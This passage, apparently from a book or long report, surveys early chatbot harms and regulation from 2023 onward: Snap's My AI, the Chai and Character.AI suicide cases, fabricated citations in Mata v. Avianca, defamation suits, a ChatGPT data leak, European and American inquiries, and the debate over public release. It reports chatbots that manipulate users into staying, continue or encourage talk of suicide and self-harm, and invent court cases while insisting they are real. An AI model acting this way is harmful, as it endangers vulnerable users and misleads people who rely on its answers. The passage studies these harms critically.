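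In March 2023 several adults tested these safeguards by posing as minors. Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, registered as a 13-year-old girl and described a planned trip with a 31-year-old man. My AI treated the trip as good news. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, told My AI he was 15 and got advice on hiding the smell of alcohol at a party. These tests are more worrying than elaborate attempts to trick a model, because a real teenager could easily have had either conversation. But they can't show how often My AI gave such advice to children.

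The first stage of My AI's release, to Snapchat subscribers, reached a higher proportion of minors than the app as a whole, although starting with subscribers looks like a cautious approach. People aged 13 to 17 made up 25.5% of Snapchat's daily subscribers in Britain in March 2023, and 35.5% of My AI's daily users between 1 March and 18 April. They made up about 14.5% of all Snapchat's daily users in Britain in 2024.

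British law requires a company to assess the risks before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to be high-risk. In its first assessment, dated 24 February, three days before the launch, Snap rated harm to users aged 13 to 17 as "probable" and "significant", and recorded that the risk would remain high even after its precautions. It repeated this in the next three versions, up to 26 May. A company that reaches this conclusion must consult the regulator, the ICO, before going ahead, but Snap had not done so. Snap also declined to share its assessment when the ICO first asked, so the ICO issued a formal demand.

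In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had broken the law, and proposed to stop it from processing British users' data for My AI until it had produced an adequate assessment. Snap replied that staff had recorded the wrong level for the remaining risk to teenagers, which should have been "medium", and that nobody had noticed the mistake in four successive versions. The ICO noted inconsistencies in Snap's account but accepted it, partly because of a senior executive's signed statement.

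Snap submitted a much more detailed fifth assessment on 22 November, almost nine months after the launch. In May 2024 the ICO decided that this version complied with the law and took no enforcement action, so Snap was not penalised for completing the assessment after it had released the chatbot. The decision covers only the adequacy of the assessment and the duty to consult, not whether My AI was safe for teenagers.

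### The death in Belgium

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties, a father of two, had died by suicide after about six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot character on an app called Chai. The newspaper did not give his real name. He had become extremely anxious about climate change and discussed it with the chatbot. In the conversations, which his widow showed to La Libre, the chatbot wrote jealous messages about his wife. When he wrote about ending his life, it continued the discussion instead of directing him to help.

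The widow believed that her husband would still be alive without the chatbot. Her view deserves weight because she knew him and had read the conversations, but his severe anxiety had begun before those six weeks. The conversations are good evidence that Chai lacked an adequate response to a user in danger. They can't show whether his anxiety would have led to his death without the app, or whether a better reply would have saved him. Chai said it had added a notice directing users to help when they discussed suicide.

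Companion apps may also encourage long conversations by design. A later working paper co-written by Julian De Freitas, described in the Harvard Gazette article *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), examined how apps including Chai and Replika responded when users said goodbye. Many used emotionally manipulative messages, and users then stayed longer, in some cases sending up to 14 times as much after the goodbye. This is better evidence about engagement than about harm, since a person can stay longer without becoming unwell. But an app that makes leaving difficult serves lonely or distressed users poorly.

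### Character.AI and Sewell Setzer

Character.AI, whose two founders had worked on LaMDA at Google, lets users create characters for other people to talk to. By October 2024 it had more than 20 million monthly users, who spent over an hour a day there on average, according to *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025). More than half of the users were 24 or younger.

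Lee and Joseph analysed 2.1 million greetings, the opening messages that creators write for their characters. The greeting is included in the model's input, so it serves as a small part of the character's instructions. Only 4% of the characters sampled had the longer definition that the site allows. In most cases the model had to develop a persona from a short passage by an amateur author, often a scene in which the user was the weaker party. The company couldn't have tested each of its millions of characters before people started talking to them.

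Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The conversations described in her lawsuit show that he had become deeply involved with a character named after Daenerys Targaryen from Game of Thrones and had discussed suicide with it.

The lawsuit went much further, claiming that the chatbot had encouraged his death and that he believed he was in love with it. Garcia's lawyers also argued that the company had few means of protecting him or alerting an adult, and that the chatbot had presented itself as a friend, a lover and even a psychotherapist (LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) summarises the filings). Some claims, such as whether the app displayed a crisis message, are fairly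 easy to check against records, but whether the chatbot caused his death is harder to establish. The family said he had become withdrawn after he started using the app, which fits their explanation, but teenagers can become withdrawn for other reasons, and this can lead them to spend more time with a chatbot.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defective product, and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling did not decide any facts about Setzer's death, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the claims are true and asks whether they would be enough to support a lawsuit.

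Technology companies have often relied on Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected that defence for chatbots. The law would have been a poor fit for Character.AI anyway, because the company's own model wrote the replies, even though users wrote the characters.

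No jury considered the question of cause. Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 reported in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. In all, the settled cases involved the suicides of two teenagers, according to Kang's *Google, Character.AI To Settle Suicide, Violent Content Suits* (2026). Defendants settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so the agreements are not evidence either way about what caused the deaths. Families also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in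 2025.

In November 2025, 21 months after Setzer's death, Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat. Kentucky still sued the company in January 2026, and in October the state published allegations it had previously blacked out, including examples from 2025 of chatbots encouraging users to harm themselves. The state accused the company of subjecting children to an "ill-planned, uncontrolled experiment", according to NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*. The quoted replies would be alarming in any setting, but the circumstances in which users obtained them and some of the users' ages are unclear.

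The company filed for bankruptcy the same month, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). It hoped to sell the business by the end of the year and said it would otherwise shut down the platform. Forty state attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). Replika's experience in 2023 suggests that a sudden closure could also distress users of Character.AI, which more than 20 million people still use each month.

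### What could establish cause

When a chatbot app has very many users, a user's suicide soon after a conversation with it is weak evidence that the app caused the death. Suppose a million teenagers use an app, and 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year without it. About 100 users would then die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect, and some of them would have told the chatbot about their despair.

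What matters is how far the app changes the risk. If $r_1$ is the death rate among users and $r_0$ is the rate the same people would have had without the app, the share of users' deaths that the app accounts for is

$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1}$$

If the app raised the death rate from 10 to 12 per 100,000, it would account for 2 in every 12 deaths, or about 17%. That would be a serious public health problem, but any particular death would probably have happened without the app. American civil courts usually require proof that the app more likely than not caused the death, and rates alone would show that only if the app more than doubled the risk.

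Finding $r_0$ is difficult. De Freitas and colleagues point out that people who are already lonely or depressed may be more likely to download a companion app, so a higher death rate among users would not show that the app was responsible. The app could also lower the risk. They cite studies in which some Replika users reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts. Those reports may be accurate, but people harmed by an app are less likely to stay on it and answer surveys.

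For an individual death, the most useful evidence would be the complete conversations with timestamps, rather than extracts chosen by either side, together with medical records and accounts from family and school that start before the person first used the app. An investigator could then see whether the person's condition changed after they started using it, whether the chatbot introduced the idea of suicide or responded to it, and what else was happening in the person's life. If the chatbot raised the idea first and kept returning to it, a causal role would be much more likely than the average figure suggests. This evidence could support a reasonable verdict, though it would still leave some doubt.

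Experiments could provide firmer answers about design. A company couldn't ethically give anyone a chatbot it expected to be dangerous, but it could randomly assign users to one of two responses to distress, both of which experts considered safe, and ask about suicidal thoughts some weeks later. The trial would measure suicidal thoughts rather than deaths because deaths are too rare for a trial of ordinary size to detect a difference.

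Character.AI's ban on minors could also let researchers compare people just under 18 with people just over 18, before and after November 2025, to see whether the younger group's mental health changed. Teenagers who lied about their age would make any effect harder to detect, and distress at losing a companion could hide a benefit of the ban. The comparison would also need the company's usage records, and the bankruptcy court may have to decide what happens to them. Handing them to a buyer could endanger children's privacy, while destroying them would make it much harder to find out what the app had done.

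## False statements, leaked data and the first regulators (2023)

Invented citations were among the first chatbot errors that courts dealt with, probably partly because anyone can look up whether a court decision exists, while it is very hard to prove that a chatbot contributed to a death. Also in 2023, two men whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to crimes turned to lawyers, a software fault exposed some users' payment details, and regulators in Italy and the United States began investigating OpenAI.

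### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. On 1 March his lawyers filed a reply that cited several court decisions that did not exist. The judge later reconstructed how those decisions came to be cited in the reply (Castel, 2023, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*).

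Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from news reports and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the convention's deadline, and it generated an answer to that effect without citing any cases. When Schwartz then told it to "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", it made up cases and holdings.

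His prompts probably encouraged this, because they asked for decisions that supported a stated conclusion. ChatGPT could imitate a court decision as easily as Galactica had imitated citations. One invented decision, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, had a docket number and a panel of three real judges, but its content was much less convincing than its form. It cited both non-existent cases and real cases about other subjects. It began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

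Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cases. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find seven of the decisions. The judge could not find several of them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got more time by saying he was on holiday, but Schwartz was the one who was away. LoDuca then filed excerpts that Schwartz had got from ChatGPT, which had also supplied the cases.

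In an affidavit on 25 May, Schwartz admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT. He attached screenshots in which he asked it, "Is Varghese a real case", and it replied that the case was real and available in the main legal databases. The affidavit suggested that this answer had misled him before he relied on the cases. In June he said instead that he had asked the question only after Castel raised the possibility of sanctions on 4 May, and that by then he already suspected the cases were fake. Castel treated the shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith.

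The question would have been a poor check whenever he asked it, because ChatGPT answered it the same way it had written the cases, without consulting any court records. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision. He testified that he had looked for Varghese and could not find it, but he had not told the court.

On 22 June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made the lawyers write to Mata and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented decision. Because he had raised sanctions himself, rather than at Avianca's request, he had to find bad faith, not just careless research, to impose them. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, and that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March. The penalty was therefore largely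 for what they did after Avianca's warning. OpenAI was not a party, and the court did not consider whether it shared the blame.

### Similar filings since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of later cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually false citations, and a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. He had found 1,455 by 17 May 2026. The count reached 2,184 on 10 October, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. In November, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) put it at more than 2,000, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers. Most of the others involved people representing themselves.

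Vaquill AI also counted the American entries that involved a lawyer:

| Year of decision | American entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

The table shows that courts are dealing with many more of these filings, but not that a given filing has become more likely to contain an invented case. Nobody knows how many lawyers use AI without a court noticing an error, and use has grown quickly. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

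The increase may also have stopped. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reported that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reported 574 American cases in the first half of the year, more than the 526 in all of 2025. Both can be true if the first quarter had unusually many cases. The apparent fall could still shrink, because Charlotin adds decisions as he learns of them, so the most recent months are likely to be the least complete.

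Only 117 of the database's 587 American entries involving a lawyer name the tool used. About half of those name ChatGPT or another GPT model, and about a third name products sold specifically to lawyers. Legal Reader reported an analysis of 3,609 errors, in which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. If those figures are typical, a search for the case name would miss nearly half of the errors, because finding a misdescription or a false quotation requires reading the decision.

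### False accusations

ChatGPT falsely described Brian Hood, a mayor in the Australian state of Victoria, as one of the guilty parties in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose at a subsidiary of the country's central bank. In March 2023 his lawyers wrote to OpenAI threatening to sue for defamation, which would have been one of the first such cases over a chatbot. Hood later dropped the matter, so no Australian court decided whether OpenAI was liable. He had learned of the accusation from other people, and OpenAI's warnings to its users could protect someone in his position only if those users took them seriously.

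An American court decided a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, who hosts a nationally syndicated radio show about guns. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters, but ChatGPT wrote that it accused him of fraud and of embezzling from the foundation. As with Schwartz, asking for the source led to more invented text. ChatGPT supplied the passage Riehl asked to see and then, according to Walters's account in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, an entire complaint with the wrong case number.

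Riehl reacted differently from Schwartz. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) recounts that he already knew about the lawsuit, had seen ChatGPT make mistakes before, and established within an hour and a half that the summary was false. He did not publish the accusation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation on 5 June 2023.

The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It held first that the output had no defamatory meaning, because Georgia law requires a statement that a reader could reasonably understand as describing actual facts. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) notes that the court applied this test to a reasonable reader "in [the journalist]’s position", who knew the subject, had experience of ChatGPT's errors and had just seen several warnings. The judge, Tracie Cason, wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that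 it could give inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025).

The second ground was fault. American law makes it hard for public figures to win defamation cases because they must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) argued that Walters was a nationally known public figure. The court agreed and found that he could not show actual malice even if a reader had believed the output, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host’s Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025). The third ground was that he had no damages to recover.

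### What the warnings did for OpenAI

When Google and others began calling their chatbots experiments, Irina Raicu wondered whether the label would protect them from liability. The Walters case partly answers her question, because the court relied on specific warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and on evidence that Riehl understood them. Calling the product a "research preview" would have done little to protect OpenAI if Riehl had taken the accusation as fact.

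The warnings also didn't end the case early. OpenAI filed three motions to dismiss, and the court denied the last in January 2024. OpenAI won only at summary judgment, almost two years after Walters sued, once both sides had gathered evidence about what Riehl knew and believed. A company that relies on a disclaimer may still have to pay for a long case.

The ruling is persuasive on its facts, because the only known reader disbelieved the accusation and did not pass it on. It is a weaker guide to cases with less experienced readers. Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before his research for Mata, and he testified, "I just never thought it could be made up." The judge rejected his claim that he still believed this in late April, but he may well have believed it when he first typed his questions. OpenAI had said in its launch announcement that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible falsehoods, but such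 a general warning does not help a reader tell which answers are false.

A company's warnings could reasonably count against it in a negligence claim, where the question is whether it took enough care, because they show it knew its product made false statements. They are weaker evidence of actual malice, because knowing that some answers will be false is different from knowing that a particular statement about Walters is false. A private person, who usually has to prove only negligence, might therefore have a better chance than a radio host, particularly if an employer or customer had believed the chatbot.

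### The fault of 20 March 2023

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on 20 March 2023 because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. The cause was an ordinary software fault rather than anything the language model had written. OpenAI explained the fault in unusual detail a few days later in *March 20 ChatGPT outage*.

ChatGPT's servers kept copies of frequently needed user information in a fast temporary store called a cache. A server fetched data by sending a request over one of a shared set of connections, reading the reply and then releasing the connection for reuse. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed on the connection. The next request on that connection could then receive the previous user's data.

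Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type, and the new request failed with an error. Occasionally it was of the right type, so the server displayed it as if it belonged to the new user. The flaw was in redis-py, a free software library that OpenAI and many others used. It began to cause problems at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when OpenAI made a change to its server that caused a surge in cancelled requests.

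Besides conversation titles, some people may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. The fault may also have exposed payment information belonging to 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. It included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of their credit cards, but never the full card number. ChatGPT revealed this information by sending some subscription emails to the wrong people and by showing some subscribers another subscriber's details on their account page.

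OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data someone else saw was "extremely low". This is plausible, since a stranger had to open a particular email or page at the right time, but the company did not give a number. It also did not say how many subscribers were active in those nine hours, so outsiders cannot work out how many people the 1.2% represents.

OpenAI fixed the fault, added checks that cached data belonged to the user requesting it, and searched its logs to find and notify affected users. Testing the servers under a heavy load of cancelled requests might have revealed the problem, though OpenAI would have needed a reason to try it. More red teaming of the model would not have revealed it.

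People also gave ChatGPT confidential information themselves, without any fault in the system. In spring 2023, South Korean media reported that Samsung employees had pasted in source code and a meeting transcript. Samsung soon barred its staff from using such chatbots on company devices. Anyone who pasted in code sent OpenAI a copy, which the company could by default use to train later models. There is no public evidence that Samsung's material reached another user.

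### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Press reports about the March fault led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an investigation, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The Garante had stopped Replika from processing Italians' data in February. On 30 March it issued a similar emergency order against OpenAI, which then blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy.

The order was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and most of its grounds were unrelated to the fault. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, to process information about identifiable people. The Garante found no such basis for using the huge amount of personal data in ChatGPT's training text. It also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it was using their data, that ChatGPT's statements about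 people were sometimes inaccurate, and that the company did not check users' ages although its terms excluded children under 13.

The Garante set conditions for lifting the order, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, OpenAI had agreed to make its privacy policy and opt-out form easier to find and to give people in the EU a new form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Users in Italy also had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's permission. OpenAI offered to delete inaccurate information about people but told the Garante that it was not yet technically able to correct it.

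A language model doesn't store a false statement about Hood as a sentence that can be replaced with a true one, as a website does. It generates the statement again each time from the same numbers it uses for everything else. A company can filter out answers that mention a name, or train the model further, but neither is the kind of correction to a record that the law was written for.

### The fine and its annulment

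The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned, and in December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had failed to inform people properly, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024). It also found that OpenAI had not reported the March fault to the regulator and lacked a proper age check. OpenAI also had to run a public information campaign about how it trains its models.

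The Court of Rome suspended the decision on 21 March 2025, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports, and the judge, Colla (2026), annulled it on 18 March 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), a law firm's notice about its client's victory, confirms that the court struck down both the fine and the campaign.

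The reason was jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, a company with its main European office in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. OpenAI had no such office in early 2023, but it established one in Ireland while the Garante was investigating. By the time the Garante decided the case, Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority, according to *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*.

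The court published its full reasons in May 2026. Legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, quoted in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), pointed out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The annulment therefore leaves open whether the company needed a better legal basis for training or should have reported the fault to the Garante.

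The one-stop shop sensibly spares a company from dealing with many regulators who might give it contradictory orders about the same product. But it works awkwardly when a company arrives in the middle of an investigation. The authority that acted on the events of 2023 lost the power to finish the case, although most of the alleged violations took place before OpenAI had an office in Ireland. Irish scrutiny of OpenAI continues and could still settle the underlying questions.

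### The American inquiry

In July 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records. Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023) described it as the strongest regulatory threat to the company so far. The FTC asked whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive practices in handling privacy and data security, and whether such practices had harmed consumers, including their reputations (Mintz, 2023). The first question covered the March fault, and the second covered false statements like the one about Walters.

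The FTC also asked OpenAI for all its public statements about its products' accuracy, all its disclosures of their limitations, and any research on what consumers understood, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. These were good questions to ask about an experimental release, because an accurate disclaimer can still fail if advertising gives the opposite impression or users don't take it in. OpenAI could easily have tested whether users understood the warning by showing it to new users and then asking them whether ChatGPT might invent a court case.

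Mintz thought the inquiry could lead to fines or a consent decree, a settlement in which a company accepts binding conditions. It has apparently led to neither. The FTC has not published its conclusions, so it is unclear whether it found too little evidence, ran into legal difficulties or moved on to other work. The demand may have made OpenAI more careful about its claims, but there is no good public evidence of that.

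### Changes to the product and changes to its notices

Italy's emergency order had the clearest effect, though much of that effect consisted of notices. People could find the privacy policy more easily, but a child could still get past the age question by giving a false answer. The right to object to training went further because it could change which data OpenAI used. In late April 2023, OpenAI also let all users turn off their chat history, which kept new conversations out of training. This changed the product itself and directly addressed the sort of problem Samsung had, but only for people who changed the setting. Neither option removed what existing models had already learned.

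The order worked quickly, probably because OpenAI lost access to a whole country until it complied. The €15 million fine came 20 months later and never took effect. The sum was small for OpenAI, and the fine concerned a version of ChatGPT that the company had replaced long before.

None of these interventions required ChatGPT to make fewer false statements. If anything, the Walters ruling gives a company more reason to display warnings than to reduce errors, although OpenAI also had commercial reasons to reduce them. In Mata, the duty to check fell entirely on the lawyers. That is fair for professionals who sign court documents, but it is less realistic to expect the same checking from people who use a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer.

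Some of the more promising changes to the product came from outside these proceedings. Hicks describes tools from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that let several chatbots search its collection of real court records instead of relying on what they learned in training. The project's citation checker compares citations with more than 18 million in the collection. It would probably have flagged Varghese in seconds, though not Varghese's references to real decisions that had nothing to do with bankruptcy.

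## The argument over testing on the public (from 2023)

In 2023 courts and regulators judged chatbots by existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and the conduct of lawyers. Those laws barely covered how thoroughly a company should test a chatbot before releasing it, so executives, journalists and academics argued about that. On 25 February, eight days after Microsoft limited the length of Bing's conversations, Mims (2023) told Wall Street Journal readers that they were the test subjects in a "massive experiment". His column, *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies’ Guinea Pigs*, quoted people on both sides of the argument.

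### The case for early release

Sam Altman had recently defended early release in a Twitter thread, which Mims quotes. He thought it was critical to show people these tools "early, while still somewhat broken", so that OpenAI would have enough input and attempts to get them right. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of systems and using what it learns from each to make the next safer.

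The case for release, as OpenAI and Microsoft put it, has four premises:

- A laboratory cannot reproduce everything people will do with a general-purpose chatbot.
- Present systems are weak, so mistakes cost less now than they would with stronger systems later.
- Schools, courts and governments need time to adapt, and they can't easily adapt to something that only its developers have used.
- Feedback from users makes the next system safer.

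If all of these are true, releasing imperfect systems early is safer than working in private for years and then releasing a powerful one all at once.

There is good evidence that laboratory testing misses problems, including OpenAI's experience with GPT-3's customers and the poor performance of Meta's safety classifier on real conversations. A critic can accept this and still object to the number of people involved. Defenders can reply that small trials miss the effects of mass use, such as the flood of AI-generated answers on Stack Overflow. But that is a reason to enlarge a trial in steps until such effects appear, rather than to start with everyone.

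It is less clear that the mistakes of weak systems do little harm. Some of the harm, such as the invented court cases, came from the systems' weakness, and even a weak chatbot can give a suicidal person a terrible answer. But defenders can accept that some people were seriously harmed in 2023 and still expect the same carelessness to do more damage with a stronger system.

That reply works only if the lessons from a weak system apply to a stronger one. Mollen describes research suggesting that larger models can develop abilities smaller ones lacked, at sizes nobody can reliably predict. Other researchers dispute this and think some of the sudden jumps in ability come from how people measure performance. Mollen treats the uncertainty as a reason to test models in real settings, because benchmarks may not detect a new ability. The same uncertainty also limits what a company can learn about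 its next model by releasing the current one.

Raicu described a problem with the argument about adaptation well. She called the releases a vast experiment in how quickly regulators, courts, teachers and artists could adapt, and none of these people had asked to take part. A persuasive reply is that they would have had to adapt eventually, and that a later, larger change would have been harder. But people also need some time between releases. ChatGPT, Bing Chat, GPT-4, Claude and Bard all reached users within four months, so a teacher who had worked out what to do about the first soon had four more to consider.

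Feedback from users also had commercial value. Mims explains that companies pass users' prompts and the chatbot's answers to paid trainers, who use them to improve the model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told him that firms without such data had to spend hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars on text that was not nearly as good. Because companies have this profit motive, their eagerness for feedback is no evidence that they will use it for safety, though the motive doesn't make the safety argument false.

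Microsoft also argued that it mattered who went first. Sarah Bird, who helped lead its work on responsible AI, told Mims that the company's leaders felt "enormous urgency" because other developers might lack the resources or the inclination to build the technology as responsibly. But any company can say this about its rivals, and all of them will hurry if they act on it.

Lambert partly agreed with Microsoft, although his employer was building a competitor to OpenAI's models. He said he would rather see Microsoft run the experiment than a startup, because Microsoft would at least deal with the problems once the press coverage got bad enough. Microsoft introduced its limits soon after the New York Times published Kevin Roose's conversation. But this safeguard depends on journalists noticing a problem, and the complaint from India in November 2022 got no such coverage at the time.

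### The case against

Critics argued that users had not agreed to be research subjects, and that some of the people at risk gained little or nothing. They objected that the companies decided what to study and kept the data, and that each release put pressure on rivals to release something too. They also argued that patching the software would not undo some of the harm. The critics concluded that companies should have tested for longer, on fewer people and under some outside supervision.

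Consent to take part in research requires more than agreeing to terms of use, because the researcher has to explain what the study is for and what might go wrong. A defender can reply that nobody had to use ChatGPT or Bing Chat and that the companies said their chatbots made mistakes, but this still falls short of consent to research. Fuller consent was also practical, because Meta had already asked BlenderBot 3's users to confirm that they understood the purpose and risks of the demo.

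Better consent forms would not have helped people who never used a chatbot, such as Stack Overflow's moderators or Brian Hood, the Australian mayor. Mims compares the releases with Tesla's "full self-driving" software, which the company tested in its customers' cars to collect driving data. Tesla had just recalled more than 360,000 vehicles because of the software. The comparison exaggerates the physical danger of a chatbot, but it is apt in that a Tesla owner's consent to try the software doesn't cover the pedestrian in front of the car.

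The claim that people at risk gained little needs a similar distinction between groups. Tens of millions of people chose to use ChatGPT, most of them for free, and presumably many found it useful. For them the benefits often outweighed the risks, but not for the workers in Kenya who read descriptions of abuse, or for anyone falsely described in a chatbot's output as having committed a crime.

The companies published some of what they learned. Microsoft described its first week, and OpenAI explained its March software fault in detail. They also had a good reason to keep users' conversations private, but Microsoft could have published its failure rates without revealing anything about an individual user.

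Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the releases could do irreversible harm. According to Mims, her research shows that people learning about something new form a lasting opinion within a narrow window, so a falsehood stated confidently at that moment can do lasting damage. She compared the releases to putting a substance in the drinking water to find out whether it causes cancer, and said, "After, you can't take it back."

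The comparison is a little unfair, because people can't easily avoid tap water or taste a carcinogen, while they can stop using a chatbot and sometimes recognise a bad answer. Mims's column also cites no measurement of how long beliefs acquired from a chatbot last. Kidd's argument is stronger for people who read generated text elsewhere without knowing its source, and it plainly applies when someone dies.

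Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought the releases were premature because nobody yet knew how to stop the models making things up. He noted that drugs, new forms of transport, advertising and broadcasting all have standards for what companies can release to the public, and that AI had none. Lambert also expected a lot of harm, but thought it was better for people to know it was coming. A small, well-publicised trial could also have warned them, though probably far fewer people would have paid attention.

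### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which many prominent figures in AI signed. As Mollen recounts, the signatories argued that AI laboratories were in an uncoordinated race to develop and release systems whose effects on society nobody could know or control. They urged the laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to understand the systems better and develop safety protocols and better governance, but no pause followed.

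The signatories used the word "experiments", but their main demand concerned training new models. ChatGPT and Bing Chat could have stayed open during the pause, with the same users and the same notices. The letter therefore did little for the people Mims called guinea pigs. Someone could support the pause and also support the public release of existing chatbots without contradiction.

The signatories and OpenAI disagreed more deeply about how to understand a system. The signatories wanted the laboratories to understand their models before building stronger ones, while OpenAI believed that much of this understanding comes from watching the public use the models. A pause might have served both aims, because researchers could have spent six months studying chatbots that millions of people were already using. But OpenAI would have lost time to its competitors, a worry Bird had also expressed,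 and a voluntary pause works only if every important competitor joins.

### Van de Poel's conditions

Neither the critics nor the companies said how much testing would be enough, or what would make a public trial acceptable. Van de Poel (2016), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, had already proposed an answer for technology in general. He started from four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had set out for medicine: non-maleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (doing good), respect for autonomy (protecting people's ability to make their own choices) and justice (sharing risks and benefits fairly, using fair procedures and protecting vulnerable people).

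He then went through three sets of rules for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazis' medical experiments; the Declaration of Helsinki; and the Common Rule, which governs federal research in the United States. He worked out which principle each rule served and rewrote it to suit the introduction of a new technology. He ended up with sixteen conditions, including one about who is responsible for what.

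Informed consent needed the most revision. Martin and Schinzinger, who first described engineering as a social experiment, had made it their main test. Van de Poel objected that it is often impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect, and that requiring each person's consent would let any individual veto something that might benefit everyone else. People also can't be properly informed about risks that nobody knows yet. He therefore replaced individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. To prevent a majority from sacrificing a few people, he added that those affected must be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and that vulnerable people need extra protection.

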